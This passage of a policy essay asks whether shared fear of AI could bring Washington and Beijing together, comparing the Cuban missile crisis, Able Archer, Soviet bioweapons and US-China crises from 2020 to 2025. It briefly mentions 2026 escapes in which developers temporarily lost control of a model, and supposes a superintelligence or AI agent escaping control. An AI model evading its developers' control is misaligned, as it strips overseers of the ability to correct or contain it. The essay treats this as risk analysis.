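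Investigators might be able to show that nobody had intended the harm, but they would quickly need records from companies in both countries, which governments would find hard to arrange during an emergency. Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation*, a Chinese opinion piece from November 2026, lists crisis communication among the areas where the two countries most need to work together. A communication line that officials already used for routine matters would let both leaders ask what had happened before they decided whom to blame.

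## What frightened leaders did in the nuclear age

At least once during the Cold War, a head of government believed that a nuclear war might start within days. Experimenters who threaten students with electric shocks cannot reproduce that fear. The hope that a shared fear of AI could bring Washington and Beijing together rests mainly on two episodes, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and Able Archer, a NATO exercise in 1983.

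### From threats to bargaining in October 1962

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. His first worry was credibility. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* quotes him telling his advisers that he should have said a month earlier that the United States did not care about such missiles. But he had said he would not allow them, so he thought doing nothing would increase the risks.

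Six days later Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, which he called a quarantine. In his letter to Khrushchev of 22 October 1962, he wrote that he had worried most that Moscow might misjudge American "will and determination". Khrushchev's reply of 23 October accused the United States of aggression. On 24 October, as American bombers went to the highest alert short of war, Khrushchev warned of "the abyss of a world nuclear-missile war" (quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday*, 2010). Kennedy wrote on 25 October that he regretted that Khrushchev still did not understand him. Kennedy had also sent a short note asking both sides to be prudent, but each man mostly explained why the other was to blame.

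Parts of Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 are just as angry, and he still called the blockade piracy. But he also wrote that Kennedy seemed anxious about the fate of the world, and that preserving peace should be their "joint concern". He said he had been in two wars and knew that neither leader would be able to stop a third. He compared the crisis to a knotted rope. The harder the two of them pulled, the tighter the knot would get, until even the man who tied it could not undo it and somebody would have to cut it.

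This is almost the whole shared-danger view, including the hope that the two men could untie the knot together. Khrushchev also described the security dilemma, writing that a cannon can defend a border but, with enough troops behind it, can also open the way for an attack.

Khrushchev sincerely feared nuclear war, but he was also being dishonest. He insisted that every weapon in Cuba was defensive, although some of the missiles could reach Washington. He also did not clearly promise to remove them. He wrote only that if Kennedy pledged not to invade Cuba, Soviet military specialists would no longer need to be there and the question of the weapons would look different.

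The next day, in a message broadcast on the radio, Khrushchev demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked in Soviet archives, concluded that Khrushchev had come to think an immediate American attack less likely. If they are right, he was most conciliatory when he was most afraid and asked for more as his fear eased.

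Meanwhile both leaders were losing control of events. Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without Moscow's permission, killing the pilot, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. On the White House tapes from that day, Kennedy argues, against most of his advisers, that the world would see a trade over Turkey as fair. His public reply to the letter of 26 October did not mention Turkey and asked first for work on the missile bases to stop. In return he offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba. That evening his brother Robert privately told the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months if Moscow kept this secret.

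Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba, and in his letter he thanked Kennedy for his "sense of proportion". The two governments never signed an agreement. A later American memorandum, published by the State Department, describes their understanding as implicit and "never formally buttoned down". It held because each side could see whether the other was keeping it. American planes, for example, photographed the missiles on the decks of departing ships.

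### What fear can explain about the outcome

Khrushchev had other reasons to retreat. Bernstein puts the American arsenal at about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet one at about 3,000, and the US Navy controlled the sea around Cuba. A losing leader may talk about a common danger because it is the most dignified way to give in.

Kennedy is better evidence for the shared-danger view. He made a concession even though he had the stronger position. He had read a popular history of July 1914 and did not want to repeat those events. But he hid the concession from the public and from much of his own government, so for years many Americans believed that firmness alone had won. A president who made a secret deal over AI might likewise teach his successors that threats work.

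Two agreements followed in 1963. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962 had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and in June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the "hotline". This was an easy step because it required no trust and neither side had to give up a weapon.

In August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) counts Soviet concessions on the test ban among the effects of Khrushchev's fear. However, negotiations had begun in 1958, the public was alarmed about radioactive fallout, and both governments wanted to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Both then moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before.

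### Blight and Cohen on learning from fear

Political theorists used to say that leaders who could see the results of a war in a crystal ball would never start one. In *The Shattered Crystal Ball*, James Blight, who trained as a psychologist, argues that the leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did look ahead, foresaw catastrophe and stepped back. In his view, fear improved their judgement by making an abstract danger real to them. He drew on interviews and conferences with people who had taken part in the crisis. But they were remembering it decades later, knowing that it had ended well, and someone who had been frightened and confused could easily remember having acted wisely.

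In *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), Michael D. Cohen argues that new nuclear powers are dangerous at first because their leaders believe nuclear threats will get them what they want. These leaders judge by the examples that come to mind most easily, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. During the 1956 Suez crisis, for instance, Khrushchev threatened Britain and France with rockets. Britain and France withdrew mostly because of American pressure, but Khrushchev concluded that his threat had worked. In Cohen's account, such leaders keep making threats until they cause a crisis that terrifies them, and then they become more careful.

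According to Kang's review, also titled *When Proliferation Causes Peace*, Cohen counts a leader as afraid only if the leader expects nuclear escalation and massive destruction within hours or days. A healthy respect for nuclear weapons is not enough. The table shows the three cases Cohen relies on most in his 2015 article, with another possible reason for the change in each.

| Leader | Before the fear | When Cohen dates it | Afterwards | Another possible reason |
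|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khrushchev | Ultimatums over Berlin, missiles in Cuba | October 1962 | No more ultimatums, progress on the test ban | The Berlin Wall had already stopped East Germans from fleeing |
| Mao Zedong | Fighting with Soviet troops on a disputed river island | 1969 | No further attacks on Soviet positions | Soviet forces were far stronger |
| Pervez Musharraf of Pakistan | War at Kargil in 1999, crisis with India in 2001–02 | May 2002 | Secret talks with India, less violence in Kashmir | American pressure after September 2001, and militants' attempts to kill him |

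Cohen considers several rival explanations for the change. He argues that stronger defences cannot account for it, because nothing prevented Khrushchev from issuing another ultimatum over Berlin. The mere existence of nuclear weapons cannot explain it either, since the three leaders already had them when they behaved recklessly. The leaders could also have given up threats because threats rarely work. Cohen (2013), in *North Korea, Nuclear Weapons, and No Good Options*, cites research in which nuclear threats intended to change the status quo succeeded only about 20 per cent of the time. But Khrushchev tried again over Berlin after failing in 1959 and 1961, so failure alone had not taught him to stop.

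### Fear without control

Cohen adds that in laboratory experiments, fear made people avoid risks if they believed they had some control over what frightened them. It had much less effect on people who thought they had no control or complete control.

Fidel Castro did not command the nuclear weapons in Cuba. On 27 October 1962, he thought an American invasion was almost inevitable within 24 to 72 hours. He wrote to Khrushchev that if the Americans invaded, the Soviet Union should eliminate the danger "forever". Thirty years later he said he would have been ready to use nuclear weapons. He was in the same crisis as Kennedy and Khrushchev and at least as frightened, but he wanted to escalate.

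Cohen explains this by Castro's belief that he could not prevent his government's destruction. That is plausible, but the experiments suggest only that people without control are less affected by fear, not that fear makes them reckless. Castro's ideology may also have mattered.

If Cohen is right, the prospects for AI depend on when leaders become frightened. A president who learns that a powerful model is behaving dangerously, but can still order the company to shut it down, is in roughly Khrushchev's position. A leader who believes that a rival will have superintelligence next month, and that only an attack can prevent it, is closer to Castro's. This is a reason to worry about a government that is far behind.

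### Doubts about Cohen's evidence

Kang points out that there are few cases, and that Cohen explains how fear leads to restraint but not how a rival's actions cause that fear. Cohen also leaves out intelligence agencies and the media, which influence whether a leader believes war is close.

It is also hard to establish what a leader felt. Musharraf is the easiest case, because Cohen's *Nuclear proliferation and the use of force*, the dissertation behind the book, draws on an interview with him. For Khrushchev there are several statements. In one, from December 1962, he said he was glad to have been frightened if it had helped avert a war, but by then he needed to justify a humiliating retreat. Cohen concedes that there is no direct evidence that Mao feared imminent nuclear war, and infers it from actions such as evacuating leaders from Beijing. Mao's government also put its missile forces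 on their highest alert as a plane carrying Soviet negotiators approached. Even if Mao became more careful afterwards, his fear may have made the crisis itself more dangerous.

In *MAD, not Marx*, Craig and Radchenko (2018) use Soviet archives to argue that Khrushchev had concluded by early 1956 that a nuclear war must never happen. If so, he may have backed down in 1962 because of a conviction he had held for years rather than because of a new lesson. But he held the same conviction when he issued his first Berlin ultimatum in 1958, which fits Cohen's view that knowing about a danger is not enough to make a leader cautious.

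The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because if a frightened leader had started a nuclear war, there might be no historians left to record it. According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at between one in three and even. If, for illustration, each of Cohen's three crises had a one-in-three chance of ending in nuclear war, all three would still end peacefully about 30 per cent of the time, leaving a perfect record of restraint. Recent histories of the Cuban crisis tend to treat it as both "a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe", according to Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*.

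The lesson may also fade. India bombed a site in Pakistan in 2019, and the two countries fought for four days in May 2025 with missiles, drones and aircraft. Neither country's leader had been in charge during the crisis of 2002. Cohen expects a leader's successors to have shared the original fear, but only people who were already close to power at the time could have done so.

### Able Archer and Reagan's turn to talks

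In 1983, the most important fear may have been based on a mistake. Relations between the superpowers were already terrible. On 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. From 7 to 11 November, NATO rehearsed the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. In its scenario, Soviet forces invaded West Germany using chemical weapons, and NATO responded with limited nuclear strikes, then an all-out attack.

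Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, reported that Moscow had feared the Able Archer exercise was cover for a real attack. A 1990 report for the White House took this seriously, though it said only that the United States "may have inadvertently placed" relations on a hair trigger. The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war* presents Able Archer as one of two times the world came close to disaster in 1983.

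In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, Miles disputes this with documents from across the Soviet bloc. He traces nearly every account of a war scare back to Gordievsky. RYaN, the warning system that had supposedly alarmed the Kremlin, was still a research project, and its designers did not settle its list of 292 indicators until 1986. East German intelligence had a spy at NATO headquarters who saw no preparations for war. The Soviet Politburo discussed domestic matters at its next meeting. Some Soviet forces went on alert, but they stood down on 9 November, just as the exercise reached its nuclear phase.

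The KGB's archives remain closed, and retired Soviet officials may not want to admit that they panicked. But leaders who expected a nuclear attack would hardly have relaxed when it was due. Miles makes a strong case that Able Archer did not bring the world close to nuclear war, but this does not show that Moscow had no fears. In June 1983, five months before the exercise, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told a visiting American that war could come through miscalculation, and called this their "common foe". He had reached something like the shared-danger view without an acute crisis.

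President Reagan, meanwhile, was becoming more worried. In October he watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on a town in Kansas, and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". On 18 November he wrote that the Soviets were so paranoid about being attacked that America ought to tell them nobody intended to attack, and wondered what they had that anyone would want. In January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about what ordinary Americans and Russians had in common, and invited Moscow to resume talks.

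Reagan was reading hostile behaviour as a sign of fear, as Booth and Wheeler recommend. Torigian (2021), in *Article Review 1024*, concludes from Miles's wider research that Reagan sought a steadier relationship partly because he believed in a Soviet war scare, whether or not the scare was real. However, the diary entry does not mention Able Archer, Reagan had already written privately to Andropov about peace in July 1983, and he was up for re-election in 1984.

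False beliefs can just as easily encourage threats. Torigian notes that Richard Nixon wrongly believed nuclear threats had ended the Korean War, and Khrushchev wrongly believed they had ended the Suez crisis. Reagan's change of heart achieved little at first. The Soviet Union walked out of the talks on missiles in Europe on 23 November 1983, and it and the United States agreed to eliminate those missiles only in 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev was in power.

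### The Soviet missile build-up

Cohen's theory is mainly about leaders who use nuclear threats to change the status quo. A leader can give up such threats and still build weapons faster, as the Soviet Union roughly did after 1962. Soon after the crisis, Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, told the American negotiator John McCloy that the Americans would never be able to do this to the Soviets again.

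The Soviet Union had a few dozen intercontinental missiles at the time of the Cuban missile crisis and about 1,500 ten years later. Its stock of nuclear warheads grew from about 3,000 to a peak of roughly 40,000 in the 1980s. The crisis does not explain all of this growth. Moscow had approved one of its main new missiles in April 1962, American missile production was already growing, and Khrushchev's successors gave the armed forces more of what they wanted. But the fright clearly did not persuade Soviet leaders to stop competing, and many of them seem to have decided that weakness had been the problem.

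Avey (2023) describes a theory of the "nuclear revolution" under which this should not have happened. If neither side can win a nuclear war, states should become more secure and arms races should disappear. Craig and Radchenko defend a more modest version, in which leaders may build arsenals and provoke crises but will find some way to step back when nuclear war becomes a real possibility.

Even if that is true, it offers little comfort about AI. Leaders in a nuclear crisis could step back by not firing, then go home and build more weapons, but in a race to superintelligence the building itself is dangerous. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile launchers and missile defences in 1972, but only after the Soviets had caught up. The weaker country in an AI race may similarly refuse any limit that would leave it behind.

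### The secret biological weapons programme

In the same year, the Soviet Union joined the United States, Britain and many other countries in signing a treaty that banned biological weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on weapons that included anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme continued until shortly before the Soviet Union collapsed.

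The treaty provided for no inspections, and the work was much easier to hide than a missile silo. A laboratory that studies a disease to make a vaccine can look much like one that studies it to make a weapon. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969, but this did not reassure the Soviets, who could not verify it. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to America, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

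An accident did not stop the work either. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials hid the evidence and blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not acknowledge the truth until 1992.

This counts against the idea that an escaped AI model would make a government more open with its rival. The comparison is imperfect, because Sverdlovsk was a local disaster. Soviet leaders never had to fear for their country's survival, so Cohen would not expect them to learn restraint from it. But AI resembles biology more than missiles in two important respects: the same research has peaceful and military uses, and much of it is hard for outsiders to see.

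### How far the nuclear comparison holds

By 1962, Soviet and American leaders could see the danger of nuclear weapons from photographs of Hiroshima and measurements of hundreds of tests. Craig and Radchenko describe a report that a Soviet hydrogen bomb test in November 1955 destroyed practically everything within 5 kilometres and had visible effects 300 to 400 kilometres away, although the designers had deliberately reduced the bomb's power. Nobody has seen a superintelligence cause a catastrophe, and a safe demonstration is hard to imagine. The escapes of 2026 showed that developers can temporarily lose control of a model, but not that a more powerful one could threaten a country's survival.

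The leaders also came to agree on the danger, though more slowly than people tend to remember. In March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy world civilisation. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb programme, privately told Khrushchev much the same. Khrushchev nevertheless used Malenkov's remark against him in their struggle for power. When Malenkov lost his post in January 1955, his colleagues laughed at the idea that war could end civilisation as well as capitalism. Most of them accepted it a year later, after the hydrogen bomb test.

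A Chinese or American official who warned about superintelligence today could suffer the same fate as Malenkov, and it is not clear what would convince other leaders of the danger as the hydrogen bomb test did. Kurchatov could calculate what a bomb would do, but AI researchers disagree about whether a system that does not yet exist would escape control. A leader who does not want to worry can therefore find an expert who says there is no need to.

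The most important difference is that the main nuclear danger depended on somebody using the weapons. A Soviet missile that stayed in its silo did America no harm, so each government could rely on deterrence. Some AI dangers, such as its use to disarm a rival, work the same way. Loss of control does not, because it requires no attack and a threat of retaliation would not deter an AI system.

This makes restraint a greater sacrifice than it was in the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy gave up some ageing missiles in Turkey and Khrushchev gave up a base he had only just started to build, and both countries remained nuclear powers. Two leaders who agreed not to build superintelligence would give up the very thing they were competing for, and they would be much less able to check on each other. But superintelligence could be dangerous even if nobody intended harm, which gives each leader a selfish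 reason to hold back, even from a project the rival could never stop.

The nuclear danger most like that of superintelligence was fallout. It came from a country's own tests as well as its rival's, it harmed the citizens of both, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric explosions from far away. The United States and the Soviet Union managed to ban the tests that spread it, but they continued the arms race with underground tests.

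## What US-China crises from 2020 to 2025 show

Most of the nuclear evidence comes from earlier leaders. The United States and China have had crises since 2020. Xi Jinping was in power throughout, and Donald Trump was president at the start and end of the period. If the situation forces rivals to escalate, the two countries should have escalated whoever was in office. If fear of a common danger draws rivals together, they should have talked more as the danger grew.

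The last column of the table gives the explanation that seems to fit each episode best, though several episodes fit more than one.

| Episode | Pressure on leaders | Result | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, 2020 | Severe in both countries, but weeks apart | Blame | Domestic politics |
| General Milley's calls, October 2020 and January 2021 | China feared an American attack | Contact | Fear that the other side recognised |
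| Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, August 2022 | Neither government could afford to look weak | Restraint during the visit, then large drills and fewer military talks | Domestic politics |
| Chip controls, October 2022 | No emergency | Lasting escalation | Structural rivalry |
| The balloon, February 2023 | Public anger in America, embarrassment in China | A break in contact | Domestic politics |
| Woodside summit, November 2023 | No emergency | Contact restored | Personal diplomacy after long preparation |
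| Geneva AI talks, May 2024 | America worried about AI, China about chips | Contact without agreement | Unequal fear |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, November 2024 | No emergency | A small agreement | Patient negotiation |
| Tariffs and rare earths, 2025 | Rapid economic damage | Escalation, then truces | Mutual economic damage |

The amount of pressure does not predict the result. Three of these episodes involved no emergency, and they include both the friendliest meeting of the period and one of its most hostile acts.

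### A shared danger that brought blame

COVID-19 should have been a good case for the shared-danger view. In March 2020, the virus threatened both the United States and China, and it would still have threatened either country if the other had disappeared.

Trump and Xi began 2020 on friendly terms. Their governments signed a trade deal on 15 January, and nine days later Trump publicly thanked Xi for China's transparency and its efforts against the coronavirus. By mid-March, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman had suggested that the US Army might have brought the disease to Wuhan, Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus", and China was expelling reporters from three American newspapers. A phone call between Trump and Xi on 27 March brought only a short lull. In April Trump suspended US funding for the World Health Organization, which he accused of favouring China.

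Each government could make its own failures look smaller by pointing to the other's. Local officials in Wuhan had reprimanded doctors who tried to warn their colleagues, and Trump, who faced an election in November, had played down the virus for weeks.

The danger also reached the two countries at different times, so their leaders were never most frightened in the same week. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January, when the United States had barely any known cases. By the time Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March, China was reporting very few new infections and had begun to present its response as a model.

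Finally, each country could do a good deal to protect itself from COVID-19 without the other's help, and both closed their borders and developed their own vaccines. A country could not shut out another country's runaway superintelligence in this way, so the practical case for cooperation would be stronger. But the temptation to blame the other side would be just as strong. Trump did not come to see Xi as a partner, even though COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans and put Trump himself in hospital.

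### General Milley's calls

In the autumn of 2020, American officials came to believe that China feared an attack. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the American armed forces, later gave a timeline in a memorandum for members of Congress, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. In August, Chinese scholars expressed alarm that the Trump administration might provoke a conflict to win the election. In September, officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) said that China's leaders shared this fear. By 21 October, foreign media were reporting that all five of China's regional commands were on high alert.

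The next day the defence secretary, Mark Esper, told Milley to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. The two generals spoke by secure video link on 30 October. In Senate testimony quoted in PBS's *Gen. Milley explains his calls with China over concerns about President Trump*, Milley summed up his message as "We are not going to attack you."

This is the clearest example in the period of what Booth and Wheeler call security dilemma sensibility. American officials recognised that the Chinese alert came from fear and tried to relieve that fear, instead of treating the alert as a threat and raising their own readiness.

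The generals spoke again on 8 January 2021, two days after Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. According to Milley's timeline, the PLA had asked for the call on 31 December, before the riot. Two weeks before that request, the PLA had refused to attend a meeting on safety at sea. It seems to have wanted contact when it needed to know what the Americans intended, and to have cared much less about routine meetings.

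Milley noted reports that the PLA was reducing its readiness by 30 January. The calls may have helped, but Joe Biden had become president ten days earlier, which would have ended any fear of a plot by Trump. Milley also had a reason to present the calls as routine. DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021) recounts that a book had described them as secret and claimed that he had promised to warn China if he received an order to attack. Milley testified that he had coordinated both calls with the Pentagon's civilian leaders. Trump said that Milley had committed treason if the book's account was true, which shows that an official who reassures a rival takes a political risk even when following a superior's orders.

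The first call took place eight days after Esper's order. Milley explained that requests had to go through the defence attaché's office at the embassy in Beijing, that calls took days or weeks to arrange, and that he had no other means of reaching the PLA. Eight days was soon enough in October 2020 because nobody was about to attack, but it would be far too slow if an AI agent were spreading through both countries' banks.

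### Taiwan and the balloon

US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan on 2 August 2022. China regards the island as its own territory and had objected strongly to the visit. Two days later, China began large military exercises around Taiwan, and some of its missiles fell in waters where Japan claims economic rights.

*The 2022 Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (Scobell, Shao and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with more than a dozen American policymakers and analysts and a similar number of Chinese ones. The American interviewees generally believed that neither government wanted a fight, and they described some careful steps on both sides. American planners chose a flight path that would keep Pelosi's plane away from Chinese forces, and China moved no aircraft close to it until it had left Taiwan. But several Americans recalled feeling in the spring as if they were watching two trains about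 to collide.

The interviews also revealed how badly the two sides understood each other:

- Biden and Xi spoke by telephone on 28 July. Some Chinese interviewees took the call as a sign that the two governments had agreed Pelosi would not go, since otherwise it would not have taken place. Some of the Americans thought Biden had made clear that he would not stop her.
- Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper, tweeted that China had the right to "forcibly dispel" her plane. American officials prepared for an emergency, although neither group of interviewees could agree on whether he spoke for the government.
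- On 4 August the United States postponed a test of an intercontinental missile to show restraint. The Chinese interviewees did not recognise this as a message until much later.
- On 10 August China published a policy paper on Taiwan, partly as reassurance. Most of the American interviewees overlooked it, and one read it as a hardening of China's position.

Two of the steps by which a leader might move from fear to cooperation failed in these crises. A private line between leaders caused a misunderstanding, and a limited act of restraint went unnoticed by the rival. Some of the Americans complained that neither country gets credit for what it decides not to do. Beijing could likewise fail to notice or credit an American laboratory's decision to delay its next model.

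Domestic politics limited both leaders' choices. Xi was preparing for a Communist Party congress in October and could not look weak on Taiwan. Biden needed Pelosi's help to pass laws, and he had no power to forbid her trip. American interviewees thought Beijing either did not understand this or pretended not to.

On 5 August 2022, China cancelled talks between regional commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea, according to its foreign ministry's *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures*. It also suspended cooperation on five other subjects, including drugs and climate change. Perry World House's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* describes these as areas important to the Biden administration. China evidently saw the talks as something America valued and could lose, so it withdrew them when they were most useful to both militaries. It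 could withdraw from an AI hotline in the same way.

The next Speaker, Kevin McCarthy, met Taiwan's president in California instead of Taiwan, and some Chinese interviewees credited the exercises with keeping him away from the island. If Xi shares this view, he may have drawn a lesson similar to the one Khrushchev drew from Suez.

The loss of these contacts mattered six months later, when a large Chinese balloon drifted across the United States in early February 2023. China said it was a weather balloon that had blown off course, while the Pentagon said it carried surveillance equipment. Under pressure from Congress and an angry public, the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a visit to Beijing, and an American fighter shot the balloon down on 4 February. The defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart that day, but China refused.

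The balloon episode carried little danger of war, but it is relevant to AI because Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If that is true, a leader who lost track of one of his own country's machines reacted by refusing to talk. A government whose AI had escaped might be just as embarrassed. Blinken did not reach Beijing until June, once the public had lost interest.

### Chip controls and the talks that followed

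The United States acted deliberately, not in a panic, when it restricted China's access to advanced chips on 7 October 2022. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had explained the reasoning in a speech three weeks earlier. He said America used to be content to stay a couple of generations ahead in such technologies but now needed as large a lead as possible. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay by a critic of the controls, traces them partly to the idea that governments could control AI by controlling chips. People worried about AI safety first developed this idea to prevent misuse by anyone, but it became a policy aimed mainly at China.

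This is the best evidence in the period for the structural claim. Calm officials looked at a rival's capabilities, imagined what it might do with them and acted first. Later rules tightened the restrictions, and the essay argues that they hindered international work on AI safety. But the restrictions were also the choice of particular people with particular ideas, and Trump has since loosened some of them.

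China did not break off contact this time. Xi met Biden in Bali five weeks later. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December and waited until July 2023 to announce limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. It may have waited because it had no reply that would hurt America quickly.

By November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in Woodside, near San Francisco, both had reasons to want calm. China's recovery from the pandemic had disappointed its leaders, and Biden was dealing with wars in Ukraine and Gaza. Several American cabinet members had visited Beijing to prepare for the meeting. Xi had also dismissed his defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had refused to meet Austin because he was under American sanctions. According to the United States Institute of Peace, the two leaders agreed to resume high-level military communication, which China had cut off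 15 months earlier.

The two presidents also agreed to hold talks on AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed serious at Woodside about setting up an emergency channel. Sullivan told the newspaper that they were convinced in principle but felt much less urgency than the Americans.

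The difference showed when officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, attributes the failure to the choice of delegates, since the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from the controls. This contrast is slightly overstated, because the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists China's science ministry and internet regulator among the participants. But a diplomat did lead the Chinese side, as the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's readout of the first Sino* confirms.

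Afterwards, the Americans publicly objected to Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese to American "restrictions and pressure" (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). Sullivan later said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. They had some grounds for this after the chip controls. Because the United States had just tried to slow China down, it would find it hard to persuade China that slowing down was good for everyone.

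The Geneva talks are therefore weak evidence on whether a shared fear of AI leads to cooperation, because only one side was afraid. China's lack of concern may also not have been entirely sincere. Daniel Remler, who took part for the State Department, rejects the idea that China was uninterested in AGI or ignorant of its risks, and thinks it was just behind.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) use the same wording. Sullivan writes in his Asialink essay that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so China had to distance itself somewhat from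 a partner to agree.

Fear had little to do with the statement. Sullivan told reporters, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), that nobody was about to hand nuclear weapons over to AI. He worried that, in the longer term, two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on anything. Both countries gave up almost nothing by making the statement, since neither wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But it shows that the two governments can agree on a danger from AI without an emergency happening first.

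In Lima, Xi also said that the "Thucydides Trap", the supposed tendency of a rising power and an established one to go to war, was not inevitable. He had political reasons to say so, since he was also telling Americans that containing China would be unwise. According to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), he credited the two presidents with restarting or establishing more than 20 channels of communication. Sullivan advised the incoming Trump team to continue the talks on AI, but found them uninterested.

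### The trade war of 2025

In early 2025 Trump imposed new tariffs of 20 per cent on Chinese goods, saying China had failed to stop the trade in fentanyl, a synthetic opioid. On 2 April he announced another 34 per cent. China matched the increase and began to require licences for exports of seven rare earths, metals needed for magnets in cars, aircraft and weapons. China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. Each government then responded to the other's increases within a day or two. By 11 April the new American tariffs stood at 145 per cent and the Chinese ones at 125 per cent, enough to stop much of the trade between them. That month, as the Cairo Review essay notes, Washington also banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China.

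The effects soon showed in both economies. China's exports to the United States were 21 per cent lower in April than a year earlier. American share prices fell sharply after 2 April and the government's borrowing costs jumped. On 12 May, after a weekend of talks in Geneva, the United States cut its new tariffs to 30 per cent and China cut its own to 10 per cent, both for 90 days. Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said that the earlier rates had amounted to an embargo and that neither side wanted one.

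The truce nearly collapsed within three weeks. Washington accused China of holding back rare earths and restricted exports of chip-design software. Ford briefly closed a Chicago factory because it ran out of magnets. Trump and Xi spoke on 5 June, and officials restored the truce in London a few days later. In July the administration allowed H20 sales to resume, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked this to the agreement on magnets.

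The same thing happened again in the autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklist. On 9 October China announced much wider controls, under which foreign companies would need its permission to export goods containing even tiny amounts of Chinese rare earths. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff from 1 November and said there seemed to be no reason to meet Xi. Two days later he wrote that Xi had merely had "a bad moment". Their officials worked out terms in Kuala Lumpur, and the presidents met in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended its new controls for a year, and the United States suspended its ownership rule and cut its new tariffs from 30 to 20 per cent. The arrangement was still in place the following September, when Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported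 that the two sides were discussing an extension.

This looks more like deterrence than a shared danger, because each government feared what the other could do to it. The two sides also backed down faster than in the other episodes.

### Why the two sides backed down

Mutual economic damage is the best-supported explanation for a retreat. In 2025 the truces came within about a month of each peak in escalation, both sides made concessions, and officials publicly cited the damage as a reason. When the US restricted chip exports to China in 2022, China could do little damage in return, and the restrictions stayed and expanded. The two cases differ in other ways, including who was president, so the comparison is only suggestive.

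Trade also suits this kind of bargaining unusually well. A tariff is public, it starts to hurt within weeks, and a government can remove it in a day. In RAND's repeated game, threats can sustain restraint only if each side can detect cheating, which is easy when the other side imposes a 145 per cent tariff. Progress towards superintelligence is harder to see and impossible to reverse. It may also bring profits until disaster strikes, with little of the early pain that would warn a government it had gone too far.

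Fear led to contact once, in October 2020, under favourable circumstances. The Chinese feared an attack that the Americans did not intend to make, so the Americans could reassure them truthfully without giving anything up. A president who intended to reach superintelligence first could not honestly offer the same reassurance. In August 2022, fear of an accident probably made both militaries more careful for a few days, but it did not keep their communication channels open.

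Domestic politics mostly made the crises worse. It encouraged both governments to blame each other for the pandemic, made it politically harder for Biden to oppose Pelosi's trip, and helped delay Blinken's. It could also push leaders towards a deal, as it may have in 2025, when Trump had to consider American farmers who had lost their Chinese customers. Leaders seem to have had more freedom when the public was paying attention to something else.

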